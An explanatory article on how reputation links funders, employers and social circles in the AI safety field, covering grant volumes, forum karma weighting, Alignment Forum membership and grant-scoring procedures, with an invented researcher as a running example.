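# How reputation links grantmakers, employers and social circles in AI safety

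## Who funds, who hires and who knows whom in AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, either through misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions. The field began around 2000 among a handful of writers and donors. It now has charities, company teams, government institutes and training programmes, but it is still small enough that the people who fund, hire, advise and socialise are often the same. Many of them came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, or from the rationalist community, which grew around the website LessWrong.

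A field like AI safety runs partly on a reputational economy, a system in which what others think of a person affects whether they get grants, jobs, invitations and trust. An invented researcher, Hanna, leaves a physics doctorate to study how language models hide their mistakes. She needs six months' pay, so she applies to a fund. The evaluator has never heard of her, so he writes to the only referee he knows by name, who mentored Hanna on a summer programme. The mentor vouches for her, which means she tells him Hanna is good and risks her own reputation by doing so. The evaluator is a gatekeeper, someone who decides access to money, a job, a workplace or an event. Hanna then wants a desk in a shared office, and the manager asks the evaluator about her because he works down the corridor. A year later she applies for a job at a nonprofit, where the person reading her application has eaten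 lunch with her for months and used to share a house with the mentor. Nobody has done anything improper, and each of them has saved hours of work. But if the mentor had disliked Hanna, the same few dozen people would probably have heard about that too.

### How many people, and how much money

In a September 2025 headcount, an analyst estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, some 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The analyst's estimate for 2022 was 400. They searched for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on the subject. Readers who knew the organisations soon found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18, while the list had 10. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with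 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them should have been counted. The list also includes Apart Research twice.

The count also leaves out academics who do similar work under another label, as well as many Chinese groups. So 1,100 is too low as a measure of everyone who makes AI safer. It is closer to the number of people in recognised AI safety organisations, who are the people among whom reputations in the field spread. Technical staff numbers had been growing by about 21% a year, so the total is almost certainly higher now.

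The fullest current list of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Its entries total about $566 million in philanthropic grants for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The compiler drew on public grant databases, job advertisements, private messages and some admitted guesswork. A few sums appear twice because one funder sometimes gives through another. The totals exclude government grants and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that all spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million.

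Most of this money passes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It accounts for $409 million, or 72%, of Manifund's 2025 total and about 54% of the 2026 forecast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower 2025 figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. If that figure replaces Manifund's, Coefficient Giving's share is still 69%.

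The fall in Coefficient's share to 54% in the 2026 forecast is less certain, because it depends heavily on $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grantees. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share is 62%.

### The funders and how they decide

The sums below are Manifund's.

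| Funder | Who is behind it | How it decides | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures | Staff investigate projects, most of which they found themselves; a typical grant needs one sign-off besides the investigator's | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | Staff choose; AI safety projects have no way to apply | $0 | $250M |
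| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | Advisers research projects and recommend them to donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic (also Macroscopic Ventures) | A Swiss nonprofit dating from 2019 | Staff seek out projects and leave most proposals unanswered | $30M | up to $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, with Moskovitz as a second funder in 2026 | Part-time recommenders rank applicants; the funders choose how far to follow each recommender | $35M | $64M |
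| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Donors to EA Funds | Part-time managers, most with other work in the field, judged open applications until the fund closed in August 2026 | $1.2M | $4M (successor) |
| Government programmes | The UK's Alignment Project, the US programme AI Forge and others | Officials invite proposals; AI Forge takes them from US universities | not counted | not counted |

The LTFF was small but unusually open to applicants. Up to 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals. Its outgoing managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that they wanted to preserve a place where people could apply "without needing an introduction". EA Funds has set up a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, for that purpose.

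Funders that accept general applications handle little of the money. Manifund marks which funders do, and they account for about $142 million of the 2026 forecast, or 8%. That figure somewhat understates how open the field is, because Coefficient also runs open calls on particular themes and its field-building team takes general applications. For most of the money, though, a project has little chance unless someone at the funder thinks of it.

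Few people evaluate AI safety grants. The funders on Manifund's list employ the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on AI safety, including operations and communications staff, and more than half of the total work at Coefficient. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post from Coefficient, suggested that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

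Other funders offer a partly independent second opinion. Moskovitz funds Coefficient and is also the source of $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, but different people judge the projects at SFF. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, so its view of a project reaches donors who have never met the applicant.

Some people also judge grants for more than one funder. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, has confirmed fifteen evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two of them, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, as advisers. Shared judgement is the degree to which gatekeepers rely on the same sources, so that their opinions of a person rise and fall together. When it is high, thirteen funders can provide a good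 deal fewer than thirteen independent opinions.

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars proposes testing how concentrated funding is by asking whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if it left. He thinks no one could for many of Coefficient's grantees. Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs his own fund, and he acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the argument. Still, his claim that Coefficient outspends almost every other AI safety funder at least tenfold fits Manifund's 2025 figures. The one clear exception is Longview, which Coefficient outspends by about seven to one.

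### What FTX's collapse did to the list

In 2022 AI safety briefly had another large funder, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. The foundation gave to work on long-term risks, including AI, until FTX went bankrupt that November. Lewars describes the damage as severe even though the foundation was a fairly small part of EA giving at the time. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) shows EA grantmaking across all causes drifting downwards from 2022. The fall did not last for AI safety, as Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025, from $168 million the year before.

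The number of funders recovered too, but for some years the new ones supplied little of the money. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and SFF were all in place before the crash. Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants, both started in 2023, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced its AI safety programme in 2025. Together these three gave about $31 million in 2025, between 5% and 6% of the total. The share from funders that entered after FTX is forecast to rise to roughly a quarter in 2026, with more than half of that coming from the OpenAI Foundation. Several grantmakers also expect billions in donations from people who grew rich at AI companies.

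### The employers

Someone who wants a salary instead of a grant can look first to the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They pay far more than anyone else and offer the best chance of working with the newest models. They also control what their staff publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers before release, and says that it affected which projects people were willing to start. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

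Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR give researchers something closer to academic freedom, and most of them depend on money from the funders in the table. A funder's good opinion can quickly change the size of one of these organisations. Redwood had about ten people in the 2025 headcount, and a year later Coefficient Giving announced that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Coefficient Giving has also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

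Governments were the last to enter the field. Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office accounted for about an eighth of the 2025 headcount, slightly more than the frontier labs, though the labs' figure is doubtful because the policy list omitted Anthropic. Nonprofits and university groups employed most of the rest. People move between all these kinds of employer. Paul Christiano, for instance, left OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US centre.

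### Why the field recruited from two small circles

AI safety mostly could not draw its people from universities, as a scientific field normally would. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but by 2005 its staff had turned to the danger such a system might pose. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the early discussion to mailing lists on transhumanism, the view that technology could and should take humanity beyond its present limits. MIRI's members spent years there talking with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the late 2000s, Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong attracted a wider following known as the rationalists, who valued quantitative reasoning and a willingness to accept unwelcome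 conclusions.

Personal introductions mattered from the start. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor at the time, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

A group of Oxford academics gave effective altruism its name in 2011. Its members asked where a donation or a career would do the most good, and a growing number of them concluded that the answer was reducing the risk from AI. Their outlook differed from MIRI's. According to Campos and Schiff, the newer group thought that AI would advance gradually and that its safety problems were hard but tractable, so it made sense to work closely with the companies building the systems. The group also had funding from Open Philanthropy, which began a programme on AI risk in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and had granted $330 million for the field by 2023.

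David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A funder in 2016 who wanted to back a newcomer therefore could not ask for a degree in AI safety, which no university taught, or for much of a publication record. Campos and Schiff note that funders had to choose people and teams without the usual signals of credibility. Funders could judge a person by what he or she had written online and by the opinions of people they already trusted, both of which were easiest to find for someone in their own circle. People in those circles were also the most likely to want the work, because they already believed that the problem was real.

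The habit has outlasted its origins partly because it is practical. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently hired for his own small team, told Transformer that he can just message an acquaintance, whereas with an unknown applicant, "Well, now I have to vet you." Judging a stranger well enough to fund or hire them takes time and effort, and most of that work is already done for an acquaintance.

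Meanwhile, many more people without connections are trying to enter the field. Safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the whole field in 2025. Most of them will have no old friends at Coefficient or Redwood, so they need another way to become known.

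## How public writing and forum votes build a reputation

Many people without connections try to become known by writing in public. In AI safety, they mostly write on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where readers vote on posts and comments. A post's points are called karma. Votes on everything someone has written also add up to that person's own karma, which appears on their profile.

Suppose that Hanna, the invented researcher with a physics doctorate, has no mentor and publishes her first experiment on LessWrong. A moderator reads it before it appears on the site, because moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, as *From paperclips to bombs* describes. A few people then vote on it. Posts with more karma stay on the front page longer, so the first day's votes largely determine how many people read hers. Some of those readers evaluate grants or hire researchers. One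 of them might leave a comment, invite Hanna to a workshop, or remember her name when she applies.

Most posts don't get nearly that far. Six consecutive LessWrong posts from the evening of 31 December 2025 scored 147, 36, 27, 19, 8 and 6. The top score went to an update of a well-known forecast of AI progress. A small study of what goes on inside language models, the sort of thing Hanna might write, got 8.

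### How much each vote counts

A reader can click once for a normal upvote or downvote, or hold the button for a strong one. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote's value rises much more with karma. jimrandomh and other LessWrong users set out the scale in the site's guide, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same one.

| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
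|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

Suppose five newcomers, each with less than 10 karma, upvote Hanna's post. Their votes are worth 1 point each, whether normal or strong, so the post has 5 points, not counting any vote by Hanna herself. Then a veteran with 12,000 karma gives it a strong downvote, which takes off 9 points and leaves it at −4. Four more newcomers would have to upvote the post to bring it back to zero. A normal downvote from the veteran would have left it at 3 points.

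Five regulars with 100 karma each could have outvoted the veteran, because their strong upvotes add up to 15 points. How often people use the strong vote therefore matters a good deal. Someone with 100 karma who always uses it adds 3 points to anything they upvote, while a veteran who casts only ordinary upvotes adds 2.

Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, which lets a reader reward a good argument and still mark it as wrong. Agreement votes don't change anyone's karma or the order of the comments. The EA Forum's staff removed strong agreement votes when they combined agreement with a small set of reactions, as they explain in *Forum feature update*. They added the new buttons only to comments, so a low score on a post can mean that readers thought it was bad or just that they disagreed with it.

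### What a high score reflects

Early votes may influence later ones. The best evidence for this comes from outside AI safety, in a randomised experiment that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran on a news site and reported in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the site works much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave some randomly chosen comments an extra upvote and others an extra downvote, and left the rest alone. Comparing these groups let them separate the effect of a visible score from the effect of a comment's quality.

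An extra upvote made people 32% more likely to rate a comment positively, and it raised final scores by 25% on average. Extra downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers added their own downvotes while others upvoted to correct what they saw as an unfair score, and the two reactions cancelled out. The researchers found little sign that the extra votes had merely attracted more generous voters, and concluded that at least some people had changed their opinion of the comment. The strength of the effect depended on the topic and on whether the voter saw the writer as a friend or an enemy.

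A LessWrong user pointed out in *Meta* that the same bias could affect karma there. It probably does, but the 25% figure doesn't apply to LessWrong. The experiment tested one artificial vote on comments at a general news site. On LessWrong, the first vote on a post can be worth 9 points or more, and it also affects how many people see the post. Both differences could make the effect larger. But LessWrong's readers have long been interested in such biases, and some may resist this one.

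A 25% boost would turn Hanna's 8 points into 10, still far below 147. A boost that size could decide close cases, but most of the difference between posts must have other causes, such as quality, topic or the author's existing reputation. Topic matters because general subjects have more readers than specialised ones. *Forum karma overrates some posts* suggests that the EA Forum rank posts within their own subject first, which would help subjects that seldom reach its front page.

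### Do weighted votes favour insiders?

There is little data on how unequally karma is spread. Someone copied an old list of twelve top EA Forum users into the discussion of *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*. It runs from Aaron Gertler, with 16,729 karma, to NunoSempere, with 6,677. The list omits ordinary users, so we can't calculate from it what share of all karma these twelve held. Four of them had strong votes of 9 points and the other eight had strong votes of 8. Another user in the discussion objected that insiders get up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The voting scale does go that high, but nobody on the EA Forum then had even 25,000 karma, so the largest actual advantage was nine to one.

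A nine-to-one difference in voting power is still large. The people with the most karma tend to be the most active, and *Revisiting the karma system* argues that they are probably also the most committed to effective altruism. If so, giving them extra votes strengthens whatever the group already believes. The post adds that the problem is worse for comments, which get so few votes that one or two strong votes stand out.

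Defenders of the system reply that someone who has earned karma by writing useful things is likely to recognise useful writing by others. Weighting votes also protects a site from sudden crowds of new users, which one commenter on LessWrong's *Vote strength* remembers as part of the original reason for it. Criticism of the community also often scores well. NunoSempere's *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (2024), which accused the movement's leaders of hypocrisy, reached 192 points on the EA Forum.

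NunoSempere was on that list of top users, though, so he was hardly an outsider. One reader gave the post a weak downvote and explained why at length, partly because the criticism came from "a highly valued member of the community" and people were listening to it. The 192 points are good evidence that a well-known member can attack the leadership and keep his standing on the forum, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a stranger who wrote the same thing.

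The complaint seems strongest for comments and little-read posts, where one veteran's vote can decide the score. On a post with a hundred voters, a single vote matters little, although veterans who agree can still outweigh a larger number of newcomers. Both sites could test how often this happens by recounting old votes at one point each and checking which posts change rank.

### The Alignment Forum's higher bar

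Documented cases of a grant or job that began with a forum post are hard to find. Employers and funders seldom explain publicly how they first noticed someone, so nobody knows how often this happens. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum is the one kind of invitation with public rules.

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a site for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. The LessWrong team runs it, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. It had between 50 and 100 members in 2021, according to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can post and comment without review. Membership is hard to get mainly because members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. The administrators want people whose taste they trust, so they set the bar "higher than working on AI Alignment professionally",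 and they apply it even to people whose work is excellent.

The recommended way to join the Alignment Forum is to publish good alignment work on LessWrong until members have promoted it several times. An invitation becomes likely once several members are excited about the person's work. An early answer to *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* said people could also get in by coming to the right event, or by doing alignment work that had already made their name familiar to the person handing out invitations. All of these routes depend on insiders vouching for the newcomer. The FAQ lists Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, among the organisations whose researchers belonged to the forum, along with OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. A newcomer whose post reaches the forum therefore has funders and employers in her audience.

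In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, described applying for membership three times and hearing nothing. The student had co-written a review of 70 papers with a member, but a software fault kept them from answering comments on it. They received replies only through the co-author, who knew one of the moderators. The student wrote that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier, and warned that the forum risked looking like "an old boys' club".

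An administrator apologised and explained that applications were never meant to get a reply. The team looked at them when it next decided whom to invite. The administrator also said that going through a friend had slowed things down, because the friend's contact hardly worked on the Alignment Forum, and that using the site's chat button would have got an answer within a day or so. As for the closed membership, nearly all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they didn't want to take part in an open forum, because the quality of discussion on such sites was so low. Later in 2021 the team made it easier for non-members to submit posts directly.

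A small membership keeps the discussion readable, and anyone can still answer on LessWrong. But the student was already doing the kind of work the forum exists for, and could only find out how to join by knowing someone.

### Reputation without peer review

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied these habits in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is how a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed said in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the team first looked at whom FTX's Future Fund was paying, to see who did AI safety work. They then examined four channels the field uses to spread its ideas and recruit people: web forums together with career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

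Ahmed said that people on the forums publish research without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly because they think the problem is urgent. Readers who can't wait for peer review need another reason to believe a result, and the author's reputation is an easy one to fall back on. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed also discussed how outsiders get involved, mentioning computer science professors who had taken FTX money to free themselves from teaching and thought of it as a grant like any other.

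Ahmed criticizes the field and regards much of the concern about extinction as hype, though she found most of the people she interviewed earnest. The study describes how the four channels work but doesn't measure how many people owe a job or a grant to any of them. The team began it in 2022, before AI safety became a popular subject in universities.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how often anyone checks alignment research. He searched ten papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the main result, and found none. This was a pilot in which one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers that mention such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also a little unfair to new papers, since nobody has had time to replicate them. Even so,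 readers of a new alignment paper usually have only the paper itself and what they know of its authors to judge it by.

Judges award prizes after reading the entries, while karma comes from whoever happens to be reading. A prize also makes sense on a CV to people who have never heard of LessWrong. In 2022, for example, a contest for criticism of effective altruism awarded $120,000 to 31 of its 341 entries. A prize of this kind can help someone with no karma, but if the organisers choose judges from among the field's usual gatekeepers, winning adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

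### X, preprints and newsletters

By 2026, much of the competition for attention takes place outside the forums. On X, researchers can reach journalists, officials and lab employees who never open LessWrong. *AI discourse analyzed* ranks AI accounts on X by an "authority" score. Its author collected about 400,000 posts from some 740 leading accounts and had an AI model summarise each person's views and sort them into five groups, including "The Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and "The High P(doom)ers", who think AI is quite likely to end in catastrophe. The borders between the groups depend on the model's summaries, so they may be less sharp in reality. But people on X often become known for their camp as well as their own work, and a gatekeeper may react to either.

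Research papers usually appear online first as preprints, before peer review. Transformer reports that AI safety researchers tend to prefer these and other fast outlets to journals. Researchers often present the same result to three audiences through a preprint, a thread on X and a LessWrong post. This multiplies the attention that a well-known researcher gets, but an unknown one can still be overlooked in all three places.

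Newsletters favour established names even more, because readers have little time. One reader counted nine AI safety emails in one week, averaging 2,699 words each. The few writers people read regularly can become influential. Zvi Mowshowitz, who judges grants for more than one funder, is best known for his newsletter on AI. The funders haven't said they chose him for it, but his readers had years to judge how he thinks, and few grant applicants can offer that.

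### Who cannot earn this currency

Some people do good work but have little to show in public. Staff at frontier labs need permission to publish, and the company may keep their most important work secret. Colleagues know how good they are, but a funder looking them up online may find almost nothing. The same is true of government employees who test unreleased models.

Policy workers have a similar problem. Someone who persuades an official to change a draft law usually can't write a post about it without losing the official's trust. When policy workers write in public, fewer readers are experts in their field, at least on LessWrong, where 56.5% of users work in computing, according to figures in *From paperclips to bombs*.

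Writing also takes unpaid time, which is easier to find for a student or someone with savings than for a parent with a full-time job. Both forums are in English, and long, fluent, slightly informal posts do well there. A researcher who thinks clearly but writes English slowly will publish less and may seem less clever than they are. Language models can now correct the grammar, but many LessWrong readers distrust prose that sounds like a model's, so this help may make the writer less credible to them.

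## How a reputation becomes a grant

Hanna now has a post on LessWrong and a few readers who remember her name, but no income. She needs a funder to approve an application for six months' pay, and other people's opinions of her can affect her chances before she starts writing it.

Some grantmakers invite people to apply. Coefficient Giving's staff may email a researcher they have heard of, while a stranger has to wait for a suitable open call. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets its recommenders ask organisations to apply. On Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched to help donors share evaluators, an evaluator can recommend someone who never applied.

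Hanna couldn't apply to SFF by herself. An individual researcher first needs an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for others. Then she would need the approval of a speculator. SFF describes speculators as "trusted individuals", and either its funder, Jaan Tallinn, or one of its advisers chooses them. Speculators give out early grants, and only an applicant who has one can be sure that the recommenders will consider her. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. That figure excludes applicants who failed to get one, so it doesn't measure how hard this step is. Some speculators are anonymous, so an applicant may not know whose good opinion she needs.

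Once someone is reading the application, a reference can help a lot. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published a list of invented but typical grants, grouped by how much money it would need to have in order to make them. One of the three that it would still make with only $100,000 to spend was a year's pay for a "highly-recommended" graduate in theoretical computer science. But a mentor's support didn't guarantee a grant. The fund's borderline cases included students whose project excited a fairly prominent researcher but not the fund's own managers. Rumours could also count against an applicant, even if they were too minor for the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to investigate.

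How a reputation becomes a grant depends on how the funder makes decisions. AI safety funders mostly use one of three methods: a staff member makes a judgement, the funder averages several people's scores, or a donor gives other people money to allocate.

### One grantmaker's judgement

At Coefficient Giving, the staff member who investigates a project usually needs only one other person's approval. In 2016, each recommendation needed approval from both Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. The investigator's own opinion probably matters more now.

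Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, published before the funder changed its name, lists six main considerations: whether the planned work would plausibly reduce the risk, the applicant's track record and strategic judgement, how well the applicant understands what could go wrong, cost-effectiveness, and whether the sum suits the programme. Staff weigh these "holistically", without fixed points for each. A stranger could check Hanna's budget from the form alone, but to assess her strategic judgement, the grantmaker has to read what she has written or ask someone who has worked with her.

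The funder's willingness to take risks also makes personal judgement more important. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure, because it aimed to do as much good as possible. The idea comes from start-up investors, who expect a few huge successes to pay for many losses. At an Open Philanthropy (2017) event, Karnofsky called this approach a consistent theme of the organisation's work. It is still popular in the field, and EA Funds uses the same argument for the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor.

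Suppose a grantmaker picks ten excellent long shots, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is about 35% (0.9^10). A good grantmaker could therefore have no successes after years of work, and so could a good grantee. Results are even less informative in AI safety, because nobody can easily observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. People therefore rely more on what trusted colleagues think.

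An unusual applicant needs to convince only one grantmaker, not a whole profession, which can work in their favour. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) gives an example in *Our grantmaking process*. While working at the LTFF, its managers were the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of anything less technical than papers and dense blog posts. The videos have since reached hundreds of thousands of new people. But the freedom to back unusual applicants also lets a grantmaker back someone mainly because they like them, and if the project failed, the failure would look like ordinary bad luck.

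### An average of several scores

The LTFF spread each decision among several managers. One, the principal investigator, studied the application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could then add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold. The fund raised this threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023, because it was receiving more good applications and less money. In the year to March 2023, it approved 263 of 878 applications, or 30%.

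Averaging three scores makes the result less dependent on any one person's opinion only if the reviewers make up their own minds. The ARM Fund uses the same scale, and its managers read the investigator's written assessment before they give their scores. The table uses invented scores to show how much reading the assessment first could matter with a threshold of 2.9.

| Case | Investigator | Colleague A | Colleague B | Average | Result |
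|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen investigator, independent scores | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | Rejected |
| Colleagues move halfway towards the investigator | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | Funded |
| Doubtful investigator, independent scores | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 | Funded |
| Colleagues move halfway towards the investigator | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.00 | Rejected |

The investigator's opinion makes up a third of the average when the scores are independent, and two-thirds when both colleagues move their scores halfway toward the investigator's. Even a small shift can change the outcome, since with a keen investigator the application passes if each colleague goes from 2 to slightly above 2.35.

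The colleagues may be right to move their scores toward the investigator's, who has usually spent the most time on the application and may have noticed something they missed. It's more worrying if the investigator gave Hanna a 4 mainly because her mentor praised her. The mentor's opinion would then decide most of the result, while the scores of 4, 3 and 3 would look like agreement between three people. It isn't known how far real reviewers move their scores. Many applications are so good or so bad that it wouldn't matter, but Hanna's probably isn't one of them.

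A funder could avoid the problem by hiding each reviewer's score until everyone has entered one. A reader suggested something similar in a comment on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), which announced a round of small grants with mostly public applications. The reader worried that the first few comments or familiar names would sway reviewers. One of the organisers agreed, but said the team had considered hiding scores and decided against it for that round.

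The 2.9 threshold went out of use when the LTFF closed. Its managers are giving out the remaining money in a final round, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Some of them still make grants through the ARM Fund, whose threshold, by its own estimate, is probably between 2.5 and 3. In its launch announcement, the Transformative AI Fund promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why, but doesn't mention a scoring rule. The outgoing head of the LTFF said the new team was not keeping the old name because the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and their successors had not yet earned the same reputation.

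### Money that others allocate

SFF's recommenders don't have to agree. Each estimates how much good every extra dollar given to each applicant would do. The software then lets the recommenders take turns giving small amounts to whatever they value most, until the money runs out. Tallinn decides how far to follow each recommender and can adjust the final sums.

Under the LTFF's rule, an application with independent scores of 4, 2 and 2 failed. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the one enthusiast could fund it if Tallinn trusted them with enough money. Something similar happened in SFF's 2025 round, which had a main panel of six recommenders and two special panels of three. All but $12,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organisation, came from one of the small panels. SFF also created an artificial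 recommender that averaged everyone's opinions, but it accounted for only about a tenth of the round's $34 million.

An applicant to SFF therefore needs a strong supporter more than a generally good reputation. This should help people whose work divides opinion. But SFF invites its recommenders, so the supporter has to be someone Tallinn and the organisers already respect.

Recommenders also have very little time. SFF asked recommenders in the 2026 round for about 30 hours of work and gave them about 200 applications, or nine minutes per application if they did nothing else. One of them complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the work took much longer than that, and thought they had not read a single application in full. Recommenders often used AI summaries instead, and by default they lacked the background information that professional grantmakers have about many organisations.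 SFF's organisers replied that recommenders had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided the deeper investigations among themselves. Thirty hours would still allow at most 36 minutes for each of the 50.

Someone who already knows the applicants has a large advantage here. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he had evaluated many of the applicants before, often spends far more than the 30 hours, and still felt short of time. It was his fourth round, and he thinks much of what he wrote about his first, in 2021, still applies. In the 2021 round, busy recommenders fell back on impressions they already had, or on the word of people they trusted. Organisations with credible ties to effective altruism often got the benefit of the doubt. A recommender could fund a project that everyone else disliked, but several organisations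 still went without money after other recommenders called them harmful. Applicants could also lose funding by being too close to a recommender, because a conflict of interest took that recommender out of the decision.

Lightcone Commons uses a similar method but has dropped the speculator's approval and lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field. Evaluators depend instead on an early opinion from the platform's staff, who give each application several ratings of one to five stars before an evaluator opens it.

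Habryka's advice to donors gives a rough idea of how much time trust can save. A donor who brings along an evaluator they already trust can finish in two or three hours. One who doesn't know whom to trust should allow about ten hours to get to know the evaluators, and one who wants to choose the projects personally should allow about 50. The evaluators also have a financial reason to care about their reputations, since they earn 2% of the money they direct.

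Regranting gives one person even more freedom, because a donor gives that person, the regranter, a budget to make grants without asking a panel. Lightcone Commons offers this for projects that can't wait for the next round, though donors may ask for a grant to be checked before the money goes out. Manifund handles payments for the grantmaking.ai round, whose organisers set aside $100,000 of their $1 million as regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on other people's applications. Most regranters get their budgets because a donor already trusts them, so the round gives people without connections an unusual chance to become grantmakers by showing good judgement in public.

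### Whose opinions do grantmakers borrow?

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that stopped work in 2025 because it couldn't pay its staff. Five of the field's main funders had turned it down. An SFF recommender told him that they weren't a Washington insider and had been "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

The recommender didn't know Washington and sensibly asked people who did. But the comment doesn't name them, and they could have been close observers of Green-Lowe's work, rivals for the same money, or people repeating what they had heard. SFF allows one round of follow-up questions, which gives applicants some chance to respond. If several recommenders called the same two or three people, though, that would be a case of shared judgement.

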